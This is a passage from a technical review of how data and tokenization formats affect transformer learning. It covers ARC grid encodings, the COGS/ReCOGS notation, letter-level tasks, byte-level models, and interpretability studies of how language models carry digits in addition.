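Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure to program length. They studied two restricted versions of C-RASP and proved that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the length of the shortest program. The program for limited parity gets longer as the limit on the number of ones rises, so the bound grows exponentially with the limit. Checking that a string has more than 50 ones takes a single comparison, and raising that threshold lengthens the program only when the number gains a digit. The bound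 for this task therefore grows much more slowly, and in their experiments transformers generalized almost perfectly on it.

This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the bound shows how many examples are enough, not how many are necessary. It does shift the question from whether a rule can be learned to how many resources learning it takes. For a model of realistic size, a format that requires a very long program may be as bad as one for which no program exists.

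### What changes when a model has already learned from text

These theories describe models that start from random weights and train on one task, but deployed language models have already learned from huge amounts of text. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether the limits still apply to such models. They gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, a list of symbols and asked which symbol came just before or just after a given one. The two tasks are equally easy in C-RASP, but all the models were better at finding the symbol that came after. The researchers also found stronger attention patterns inside the models for reading forwards than backwards, probably because ordinary text gives more practice in continuing a sequence.

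Further training removed this difference. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. It answered perfectly in both directions when the given symbol appeared only once. It also answered perfectly when the symbol appeared several times and the question was about its first appearance, although the larger models had done badly on this when prompted without fine-tuning. When the question was about the last appearance, for which no C-RASP program exists, accuracy fell on the longer inputs.

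Without any further training, the large models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly up to 50 tokens, though no C-RASP program can do this at every length. When the researchers asked them to copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Latin-like text, mistakes almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph, as the theory predicts. Fine-tuning GPT-2 to copy strings with repeated symbols did not fix the problem on longer inputs.

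A model can therefore do badly on a prompt because of habits it learned from text, which further training can change. Good results on short inputs also don't rule out a limit that appears on longer ones. However, the fine-tuning experiments used only one fairly small model, and a model trained on very long inputs might fail only at lengths its users never reach.

The format of a prompt can also help a model that has already been trained. Kraus and colleagues gave Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 models worked examples that labeled the positions in a problem with ordinary numbers. The models did better at evaluating logical formulas and at tracking objects as they changed places, especially on longer problems. In another test, the researchers asked the models to give the final values of variables in code without writing out any reasoning. All three models did much better when comments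 in the code recorded the old and new value at every change.

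## Testing the claim on grids, sentences and letters

Most of the evidence so far comes from sums, number sequences and artificial strings, so the effect of format could be specific to place value. Researchers have also varied the format in tasks that involve transforming coloured grids, translating sentences into logical formulas, and editing the letters inside words.

### Coloured grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the answer is a grey diagonal line, which starts at the top left if the input has two colours and at the top right if it has three.

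In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed the hardest part of ARC, which is finding a rule from a handful of examples. They generated a million examples for each of 400 puzzles and trained a separate small transformer on each puzzle. They started with a standard vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Here each patch was a single cell, and the model wrote the answer cell by cell. It got every token right on 18% of the test grids.

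Many of the model's answers had the wrong number of cells, such as 19 instead of 20. Li and colleagues had joined the rows of each grid into one long sequence, which hides the grid's shape. The cell below a given cell is five tokens later in a grid five cells wide, but 12 tokens later in a grid 12 cells wide. The model therefore had to work out each grid's width to identify neighbouring cells. Li and colleagues changed the model in response to each failure they found.

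| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| Answers of the wrong size | Pad every grid to the same width and height before joining the rows, so the cell below is always the same distance away |
| Answers that ran over the edge of the grid into the padding | Let the model attend to the padding, and add border tokens at the end of each row and at the grid's edges |
| Rows and columns hard to recover from a single position number | Give each token one position signal for its row and another for its column |
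| Confusion between cells of the same colour inside and outside a rectangle | Adjust attention according to the distance between cells, and let the model learn how much weight to give position compared with colour |
| Objects with several colours or disconnected parts | Add the number of the object each cell belongs to |

The first three changes raised the share of solved grids to 66%, and the last two rows of the table raised it to 75%. The model then solved at least 95% of the grids in more than half of the puzzles. Li and colleagues also removed some of the changes one at a time on a sample of 100 puzzles. Removing the distance adjustment from the full model lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points on average, while removing the object numbers lowered it by about 3. The object numbers helped on 42 puzzles and hurt on 38, but they made a large difference in a few. In one puzzle, where red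 cells that touch only at their corners form a single shape, they raised accuracy from 16% to 94%. A separate image-processing program supplied these numbers, so it had already partly identified the objects.

Li and colleagues conclude that the standard architecture has an inherent deficiency in how it represents grids. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because each model made only one pass over its training data and more training can make a large difference. On ten puzzles, their final model solved 0.5% of the test grids after training on 500,000 examples and 73% after a million. The standard model might also have improved with more training, although Li and colleagues report that most models seemed to be levelling off.

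The changes also don't isolate the effect of format. Padding and border tokens alter both what the model reads and what it writes, which had separate effects in addition tasks, and the position signals and distance adjustment alter the model itself. Rotating a puzzle is a cleaner test. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did much worse on puzzles about horizontal movement after a 90-degree rotation. The rule is just as simple after the rotation, but cells that were next to each other in the string are now a row apart.

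### Grids in later ARC systems

Several later systems also build two-dimensional positions into the model. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treats each puzzle as turning one image into another, placing the grid at a random spot on a larger canvas and cutting the canvas into small patches. It finds that two-dimensional positions are essential. *RoSeViT* (Liu, 2026) raised accuracy on the original ARC from 54.5% to 56.6% by separating the tokens that represent the rule from those that represent the grid. *ARCANA* (2026) gives each cell its own row and column signals and learns to group cells into up to 16 objects. *COGITAO* (2025), a study of how models combine familiar transformations, reuses the object numbers and adjustable position weights from Li and colleagues.

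Language models can also do well with grids written as strings. A language model with 8 billion weights won the 2024 ARC competition, scoring 53.5% on the private test set after extra training on altered copies of the puzzles. *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (2026), on a later version of the puzzles, also writes grids as token strings. It gives the model 40 to 80 rotated, reflected or recoloured copies of each puzzle, because a rule that is hard to see in one copy may be obvious in another.

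*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) found that models did worse when given grids as images alone than as text. Images make the overall structure easier to see, but text preserves the exact value of each cell, so the paper combines the two.

In ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, an agent acts on a grid and sees it change. The agents in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) receive the grid as text with images, as annotated screenshots, or as raw numbers that the model analyses with its own Python code. The paper argues that perception, more than planning, limits these agents, because they must find the objects in an unprocessed grid before they can reason about them.

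### Sentences and logical formulas

Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formula that states its meaning. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) studied COGS, a semantic parsing benchmark from 2020. In COGS, the formula for "Mia ate a cake" has three parts. The first, eat.agent(x_1, Mia), states that Mia did the eating, where x_1 is the act of eating. The second gives x_3 as the thing she ate, and the third states that x_3 is a cake. The numbers are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero. The test checks for systematic generalisation by using combinations of words and phrases that the training data leave out.

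For one test, the training sentences use phrases such as "on the plate" only to describe objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test sentences use them to describe subjects, as in "The cake on the plate burned". Nine earlier models all scored about zero on this test, including some that had already been trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the notation was the cause. They changed the formulas or the training sentences and trained small transformers and recurrent networks from scratch, with 20 runs for each condition. The table shows the results for transformers.

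| What the model must handle | What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name seen only by itself in training, now as an object | Deleted "x" and "_" from every variable | 62.4% | 81.1% |
| A name seen only as a subject, now as an object | Deleted "x" and "_" from every variable | 74.4% | 91.9% |
| A described subject, as in "The cake on the plate burned" | Moved some objects to the front of training sentences and added "um" to some sentences | 0% | 20.5% |
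| A described subject | Added phrases such as "painting the spaceship" to subjects and objects, with a new label in the formula | 0% | 24.7% |
| A described subject | Added the same phrases, with the label already used for "on the plate" | 0% | 82.7% |

The first two rows are the cleanest evidence in this part of the literature, because the sentences, the meanings and the model all stayed the same. The model writes each variable as three tokens, "x", "_" and a number, but the first two never vary. In the training formulas, "x" followed a comma 44,846 times, while the most common name, Emma, did so 4,279 times. Wu and colleagues think this imbalance made the models less likely to write a name there. The benefit depended on the architecture, since recurrent networks scored about 20% in the first test with or without the same deletion.

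The notation also made nested sentences harder. The training data contain up to two levels of nesting, such as "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted", and the test goes from three levels to twelve. Deeper nesting makes sentences longer, so they contain word positions that the model has never seen. If the largest position number in training is 47, the model has learned nothing about the token 48, but it must write 48 in the right place on the test. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones and renumbered the variables, without adding any deeper nesting. Accuracy on the two nesting tests rose from 0.4% and 8.4% to far above the best published results, which were 25% and 35%.

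The evidence on described subjects is harder to interpret. Moving objects to the front and adding "um" gives the model practice with descriptive phrases at unfamiliar positions without showing it a described subject. The "painting the spaceship" phrases do show it described subjects, so the rise to 82.7% reflects more than a change of notation. Wu and colleagues also point out that a learner who has seen descriptive phrases only on objects could reasonably conclude that subjects don't take them, because many languages treat subjects and objects differently.

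Simpler notation can also change the task. An intermediate representation is a simpler formula that the model writes and a program then translates into the final one. In 2022, Qiu and colleagues proposed one without variables for COGS, and models scored much higher with it. It represents "A zebra needs to walk" as need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra)), which does not record that the two zebras are the same animal. The formula could also mean that a zebra needs some other zebra to walk. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the high scores partly illusory, because keeping track of which mentions refer to the same individual is among the hardest parts of the task.

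Wu and colleagues' revised benchmark, ReCOGS, keeps the variables but replaces word positions with random numbers. A formula counts as correct if it has the right meaning, regardless of which numbers the model used or how it ordered the parts. Models no longer score zero on described subjects, but transformers average only 4.5% and recurrent networks 13.4%. When Wu and colleagues restored the original numbering, scores rose considerably because the models could use word order to fill in the variables. The old notation had therefore made some tests too hard and others too easy.

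### Letters inside tokens

A model reads words such as "strawberry" in chunks called tokens, so it has to learn which letters each token contains, but ordinary text seldom spells words out. To test how this affects learning, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (*The Strawberry Problem*, 2025) made up words of four to eight random letters, gave each its own token, and trained small transformers on 19 tasks such as deleting a letter from a sentence or reversing each word.

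The models learned the letter tasks late and suddenly, and even later when the vocabulary was larger. Cosma and colleagues then added a small module that gives the model the letters of each token. The table gives the training step at which models with four-letter words started to succeed at the letter tasks.

| Words in the vocabulary | Weights in the main model | Start without letter module | Start with letter module |
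|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

Without the module, the starting point grew roughly with the square root of the vocabulary size times the number of letters per word. Doubling the vocabulary should delay learning by a factor of about 1.4, which matches the table for the two larger models. Cosma and colleagues explain this with percolation theory. The model learns separate links between tokens and letters, and once enough of them connect, it can suddenly apply what it knows to the whole vocabulary. In any shorter experiment, the smallest model would have seemed unable to learn the task, but a larger model learned it from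 the same tokens.

Language models trained on real text learn about spelling. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) used probes on 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Every model contained information about a word's first, last and most frequent letters, and about 70% of it was already in the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before the model processes it. When the prompt contained a question about a letter, more information appeared in the later layers, and the increase was greater in larger models. The probes show that models can learn some spelling despite reading text as tokens, but not whether they use that information.

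Tokenisation is also only part of the reason models make mistakes with letters. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, found that models were worse at locating a letter when the token containing it was longer, but that their accuracy at counting a letter depended more on how many times it occurred than on how the tokeniser split the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models count letters better in words with fewer tokens. That could partly reflect word length, since longer words tend to have more tokens and more letters to count.

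Making the letters visible in the prompt helps only partly. *StringLLM* (2024) put spaces between all the characters of its test strings, so that each became a separate token. Scores rose, but Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, still averaged only 19%, or 23% when it reasoned step by step. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It found that models given text letter by letter rebuild the whole words internally and work with those.

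Success on a famous question is also weak evidence of a general ability. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the leading models counted the letters in "strawberry" correctly but still failed on slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r. The paper presents evidence that developers had trained models on the original question.

### Models that read bytes

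A byte-level model avoids the problem by reading text as bytes, the units computers use to store it. An ordinary English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. A byte has 256 possible values, so the vocabulary needs only 256 entries plus a few special symbols. The main drawback is that the same text takes about four times as many tokens as in a subword model. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) explains that a subword model therefore trains on about four times as much text for the same amount of computation. When the researchers gave a byte-level model the same advantage for its first 50,000 training steps, its loss improved significantly.

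Many byte-level models reduce this computation by grouping bytes into patches, so that the largest part of the model processes a shorter sequence. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted existing language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights to this design, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. The larger converted model was much better than the original at character tasks and stayed competitive on standard tests. However, patch-based models usually still write one byte at a time, which makes their output slow (*Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models*, 2026).

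Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, compared the two formats more directly by training a byte-level model and a model with a vocabulary of 8,000 ordinary tokens on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. Both models had about 350 million weights and used about the same amount of computation. The ordinary-token model predicted new text better, by 4.9% on prose and 9.3% on code, and recalled more facts. After equal extra training on letter tasks, the byte-level model got 53.7% of them right and the ordinary-token model got 40.0%. Each result comes from one training run. When Maliyawala and Lisal scored the ordinary-token model on passages longer than those in its training, the byte-level model appeared to do better on code.

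Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted a much larger model, the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8, without using patches. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and trained it further for about 180 hours on eight graphics processors. They tested it on *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark in which models insert, delete and swap letters, and do the same with whole words as a control.

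| Measure | Original model | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE, answering immediately | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| CUTE, after written reasoning | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Replacing a letter (a CUTE task), answering immediately | 37.2% | 71.2% |
| Choosing a Chinese character that sounds the same, answering immediately | 96.5% | 57.5% |
| School mathematics problems, after written reasoning | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| English characters written per second | 115 | 24 |
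| Delay before answering a 65,536-byte Chinese text | 4.5 seconds | 29.6 seconds |

Both versions were already near-perfect at most whole-word tasks, so they understood the instructions. The original model struggled with the letters themselves, and written reasoning removed most of that difficulty. But the reasoning can be long. On CUTE's word-deletion problems, for example, the original model wrote an average of 3,306 tokens when it reasoned first.

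The byte version lost some of what the original had learned about Chinese characters, such as their pronunciation and number of strokes. It now reads each character as three bytes and had to relearn these facts. It also could no longer write well in about half of the 22 languages Zhang and colleagues tried, a loss they attribute to further training in only Chinese and English. That training included dictionaries of Chinese words and characters, so the byte format may not account for all of its gains in Chinese.

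Making characters visible to the model was not enough for reliable counting either. When answering immediately, the byte version counted Chinese characters correctly 36.5% of the time, compared with 12% for the original. When the models reasoned in writing first, the byte version got every counting problem right and the original got 93%, so the remaining difficulty in immediate answers was the counting itself.

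Another option is to keep ordinary tokens but vary how the tokeniser splits the text during training. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to teach models about the internal structure of words without the extra computation needed to read single characters. Models trained this way learned spelling details that models trained with fixed splits missed.

### Comparing the three kinds of task

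Format also matters outside arithmetic, but its effect differs by task. The grids come closest to a case where the format blocked learning, because the standard model failed on most puzzles despite a million noise-free examples of each. But nobody has shown that a larger model or a longer training run would also fail, and language models with far more training have solved many ARC puzzles from plain strings.

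The notation in COGS distorted the test. A model could get a sentence's meaning right and still score zero because it wrote the wrong number for a variable, even though the numbers are arbitrary. ReCOGS fixed the notation, but this removed only part of the difficulty, so its low scores are better evidence of a real weakness than the zeros on COGS.

For letters, the input format mainly increased the computation needed. Larger models learned spelling sooner, and written reasoning removed most of the remaining gap. Byte-level reading improves answers given without written reasoning but makes the model several times slower on all other text, so it is worth using mainly when a model often has to work with individual characters.

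Grids and sentences cause difficulty for the same reason as addition. In all three, the model has to work out which items belong together: digits in the same column, cells in the same object, or two mentions of the same zebra. When grids are flattened or variables are named after word positions, the model has to match items using positions that change with the length of the input, as it does with ordinary numerals. Letters are different because the tokeniser has removed them from the input, so the model has to recall them from training. Spelling the word out in the prompt tests this. If the model then succeeds, the tokens were the obstacle, but if it still miscounts, it probably needs room to write out the count.

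## Checking whether a correct model follows a procedure

Most of the experiments so far measure how often a model is right. But a patchwork can be right nearly every time, as the Collatz models were, so researchers use other checks to find out how a model gets its answers.

| Check | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning order | Track each part of the answer during training | Which patterns the model picks up first | How the finished model works |
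| Contrast cases | Compare inputs that differ in one feature | Which feature causes the errors | Whether untested features also matter |
| Shifted tests | Make the inputs longer or more complex than usual | Whether accuracy depends on familiar inputs | Whether a failure comes from a wrong rule or from slips |
| Interventions | Change the model's internal activity and see if the answer changes as predicted | Whether the model uses a particular quantity | Whether it uses that quantity somewhere else, if nothing changes |
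| Probes | Train a small classifier to read a quantity off the activity | Whether the information is there | Whether the model worked it out or uses it |

### Which digits a model learns first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 million weights to add four numbers below 1,000, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, with one token per digit. The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. We might expect the reverse from a learner using column addition, because the tens depend on a carry from the units.

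Models that wrote the answer in reverse, as 0471 instead of 1740, still learned the thousands digit first, although this format should encourage them to start with the units. They also learned more slowly than with the plain format. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, who counted the examples needed for sums of two numbers, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured training time on a fixed set of a million sums.

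Zhao and colleagues explain the order with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. If we know only that one of the four numbers ends in 7, the last digit of the answer is still equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9, because the other three numbers are random. But if we know that one number starts with 9, the total is probably larger, which helps us guess the thousands digit. This is the only link between a single input digit and a single output digit that a model can pick up at the start.

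Once the model has learned the thousands digit, it can use it to learn the hundreds digit. The thousands digit equals the carry out of the hundreds column, so if it is 0 and one of the numbers has a 9 in the hundreds, the hundreds digit of the answer must be 9. The model can then use the hundreds digit to learn the tens digit, and the tens digit to learn the units digit. The training loss fell sharply each time the model's predictions came to match one of these relationships.

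To test this explanation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the reversed training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. A model that added column by column would still learn the other digits, since none of them depends on the thousands digit. But the model's predictions for those digits mostly stayed close to random guessing, even after hundreds of thousands of training steps. Random answers might disrupt training in other ways, so the researchers also trained a model on correct answers, with no training signal for the thousands digit. It still got each of the other three digits wrong about 90% of the time, as guessing would.

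The order was similar with other position encodings, in a model with 100 million weights, and in a billion-weight Pythia model pretrained on ordinary text. Two scratchpad formats that group the digits by column changed the order, but not to the one a person would follow.

These results are evidence against the idea that a human-friendly format leads models to learn a human-like method. Reversal makes the column method easier to carry out, but models learn whichever patterns in the data reduce the loss soonest. The trained models may still follow a procedure, because a method can be exact and differ from the one taught in schools.

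### Contrast cases and shifted tests

Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to identify the larger of two four-digit numbers, and tested it on pairs that differ in a single digit, such as 5293 and 6293. The model soon learned to compare the thousands digits. Around step 200 it got worse at this, apparently because it was learning to answer "equal" when digits match, and three of the four digits in these pairs match. It later learned to combine the two skills.

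In a sorting task, a similar conflict never went away. The model had to put four numbers in order, and it sometimes wrote numbers that were not in the list. Given 6589 and 6682, for example, this kind of error produces 6582 and 6689, with the last digits swapped. Two of the test lists show why this is informative:

- 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999
- 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999

In both lists, the hundreds digits 5 and 6 determine the order of the middle two numbers, so a correct procedure would ignore their units. But in the first list, the smaller of the two numbers has the larger units digit, 9 rather than 2. The model mixed up digits in 6.6% of lists like the first and 3.6% of lists like the second. Its total error rate on ordinary test lists was only 1.7%, so a standard test would have made the problem look minor.

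For a shifted test, the researchers lengthened 50 school mathematics problems by up to six clauses, each of which put another number into the final sum. All ten open language models tested became less accurate as the problems got longer, often because they left out a term or counted one twice. This is weaker evidence of a patchwork, because a model that used the right method but sometimes made mistakes would also get gradually worse. A failure is more informative when it occurs on exactly the cases a particular shortcut would get wrong.

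### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose such a shortcut for language models that add without writing out steps. They suggest that when a model writes a digit, it adds up that column, checks whether the next column to the right will produce a carry, and ignores the columns further right.

Looking one digit ahead is enough for 147 + 293. The hundreds give 1 + 2 = 3, and the tens give 4 + 9 = 13, which produces a carry whatever the units are, so the model correctly writes 4 as the first digit of 440. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to exactly 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. The units give 7 + 5 = 12, which carries into the tens, and the answer is 402. A model that looks only one digit ahead can't distinguish this sum from 147 + 251 = 398, so it has to guess whether to start with 3 or 4.

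Baeumel and colleagues tested this with five sets of 100 sums. The table gives the share of answers that two models got completely right.

| Type of sum | Example | Is one digit enough? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | Yes | 99% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Tens add up to 9 and receive a carry | 246 + 155 | No | 77% | 94% |
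| Tens add up to 9 and receive no carry | 256 + 142 | No | 71% | 80% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts, but less often than it predicts. A model that ignored the units could not tell the last two types of sum apart, so any accuracy it gained on one type it would lose on the other, and its average over the two could not exceed about 50%. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma 87%, so both must have used some information from the units.

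The predicted ceiling has the same problem. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of two-number sums, but they treat all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a column adds up to 9 one time in ten, so the rule, which has to guess in those cases, should be right about 95% of the time. Gemma 2 9B got 98.8%.

The rule better explains why longer sums are harder. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens add up to 28 and the units can carry up to 3, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. With four random numbers, the carry is uncertain in this way in 30% of sums. As the researchers increased the number of addends from two to eleven, the models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicted, though it was lower than predicted for some of the longest sums.

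On six-digit sums, Llama 3 often got the thousands digit wrong when a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634, although one might expect it to look further ahead because it writes three digits per token. The version with 70 billion weights made the same error. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results do not describe the strongest current systems.

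### Changing a model's internal activity

In a typical intervention, researchers run a model on two sums, copy part of its internal activity from one to the other, and check whether the answer changes as their theory predicts. Baeumel and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the activity of its tens neurons with their activity on 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens digits produce a carry. The probability that the model would start its answer with 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. Gemma 2 therefore uses the tens column to determine the carry.

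*Modular Arithmetic*, from the same group, looked for separate sets of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in models that write the whole answer as one token. If Llama 3 has such sets, then replacing the activity of its units neurons during 347 + 231 = 578 with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 573. Swaps of this kind had mixed success. In the version with 8 billion weights, they produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of sums with the units neurons, 33% with the tens and 69% with the hundreds. In the 70-billion version, the figures were 24%, 15% and 34%. The interventions were also large, since about 60% of the neurons in each layer studied in the smaller model belong to one of the sets.

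The sets also don't pass on carries. When the researchers copied the units activity from 347 + 415, where the units do produce a carry, the model tended towards 572 rather than 582, changing the units digit without adding 1 to the tens. Addition requires carries between columns, so computing each column independently is only part of the procedure. *Modular Arithmetic* concludes that the model probably handles carries elsewhere.

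*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of model as a "bag of heuristics". In Llama 3, one neuron activates strongly when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. No single neuron can compute 226 − 68, but together they make 158 the most likely answer. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a heuristic of this kind.

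To check that the model uses these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. On the problems that the heuristic covers, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. The problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

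The digit sets and the bag of heuristics may describe the same neurons. In a small exploratory analysis, *Modular Arithmetic* found a neuron for even results among the units neurons and one for results from 900 to 999 among the hundreds neurons. Both studies mostly cover models that read and write each number as one token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with digit tokens might work differently.

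Dalton (2026) argues in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* that nobody has found a part of a large language model that researchers can change to alter a carry while the rest of the sum stays correct. Dalton tried this with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, as it added numbers with written reasoning. Copying activity from a sum with the opposite carry gave the predicted answer in none of 64 attempts. A method that searches for the best part of the activity to copy succeeded in 1.6% of cases at an early stage of the model's final training and 12.5% at the end. Dalton notes that the carry may be spread across the model, or the experiments may have changed the wrong places.

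A model can also follow a procedure that is hard to see. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained two small transformers on two-digit addition and pushed one to use as few attention links as possible. Both added correctly. The model with few links attended first to the two digits it had to add, and then to the carry if there was one. The other model's attention was scattered across the input. Scattered attention is therefore poor evidence that a model uses a patchwork rather than a procedure.

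### Periodic features and probes

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes how models represent numbers as a helix, which combines a straight line for the size of the number with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The angles add to 432 degrees. This is one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2. A model can therefore find the last digit of 7 + 5 by rotation, without adding in columns or carrying.

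Models seem to use these periodic features. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trained probes for them on addition, then used the probes to change Llama's internal activity on questions about concepts that repeat in a cycle, as the months do. The changes steered the answers on those questions too, which suggests that the model reuses one addition mechanism in several settings.

Periodic features alone don't show that a model can add, though. *Convergent Evolution* found them in transformers, other kinds of language model and even older word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Only some of these systems clearly encoded remainders, such as the last digit of a number.

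In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for why models do better than a strict one-digit lookahead. They studied Qwen3, an open model with 4 billion weights, as it added three ten-digit numbers. They propose that it estimates the carry as a decimal and then rounds down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the last two digits of the numbers add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1. A small error in that estimate would not change the carry, but if the true value were 1.99, a small error could turn the carry into 2.

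The model's errors clustered where the exact value was close to a whole number, and random noise of about 0.05 in the estimate fitted this pattern fairly well. If the estimate is noisy in this way, 147 + 255 is hard because 47 + 55 is 1.02 hundreds, which the model can easily mistake for slightly less than 1. A model with a noisy estimate would still get such sums right more often than by guessing, as Mistral and Gemma did, but Wen and colleagues did not test Mistral or Gemma.

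Probes also read the column total and the carry estimate from Qwen3's last layer. Correcting the model's output when it didn't fit these values raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised it to 96.0%, while replacing the column total with the true one gave only 90.5%, so more of the remaining errors came from the carry estimate.

Gomezjurado's experiments on number bases demonstrated a risk in all of these uses of probes. A transformer learned one step of the Collatz sequence in base 8, and Gomezjurado used probes to try to read several quantities from its activity. Gomezjurado also ran the same probes on the raw input digits and on an untrained transformer with random weights.

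| What the probe reads from | Remainder after division by 16 | Carry out of the last digit | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input digits | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Untrained model | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Model after 2,000 training steps | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Model after 160,000 training steps | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

The first two quantities depend only on the last one or two digits of the input. A random transformer scrambles those digits without losing them, so the probe can learn to unscramble them and do the rest of the calculation itself. The probe's results differ between the trained and untrained models only for the first digit of the answer, which depends on several digits. Even for that digit, the probe was right 94% of the time after 2,000 steps, although the model did not generalise to new numbers until about step 44,000. Gomezjurado therefore recommends that every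 study of this kind report the same probe on the raw input and on a random network. This matters a great deal for carries, because a probe that finds a carry may have computed it from digits that the model only stored.

### Small transformers that learn to carry

The best evidence that transformers can learn a real procedure for addition comes from small models trained only on arithmetic. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 models on addition, subtraction or both, using numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Early versions failed on long carry chains, so they changed 60% of the training data to include more chains and other rare cases. The extra examples were not enough for a single-layer model, but 29 of the 46 models, nearly all with two or three layers, made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions.

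Quirke and colleagues found a method inside these models that first sorts each column into one of three groups by its total. A total of 8 or less never produces a carry, and a total of 10 or more always does. A total of 9 produces a carry only if the column to its right does, so the model has to look further right. In 555 + 448, the columns add up to 9, 9 and 13. The third column produces a carry, so the first two do as well, and the model can write the leading 1 of 1003 before any other digit. Unlike the one-digit lookahead, this method follows a carry chain of any length.

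Quirke and colleagues found the parts needed for this method in all 27 accurate models that could add, although different models used different attention heads for the same job. In one model, they kept 48 of its 152 components and replaced the rest with their average activity. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, whereas it retained none when they kept a random set of 48 components. In four models, changing only the carry that decided a particular digit changed that digit and no others. The evidence is strong for these models, but it doesn't show that they could add longer numbers, because each one handles numbers of a fixed length. The researchers make no claim about large language models.

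These models read and wrote digits in the ordinary order and did not write out carries. Models can therefore learn an exact method without a reversed format, which agrees with the earlier finding that balanced carry chains let models learn ordinary addition.

In multiplication, the format made a much larger difference. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps. Three models trained with a space token between the digits got 89%, 80% and 78% of the problems completely right, while a single model trained without spaces got 1%. They suggest that the spaces help because the model predicts each digit from the token before it, and a space can be used entirely for working out the next digit.

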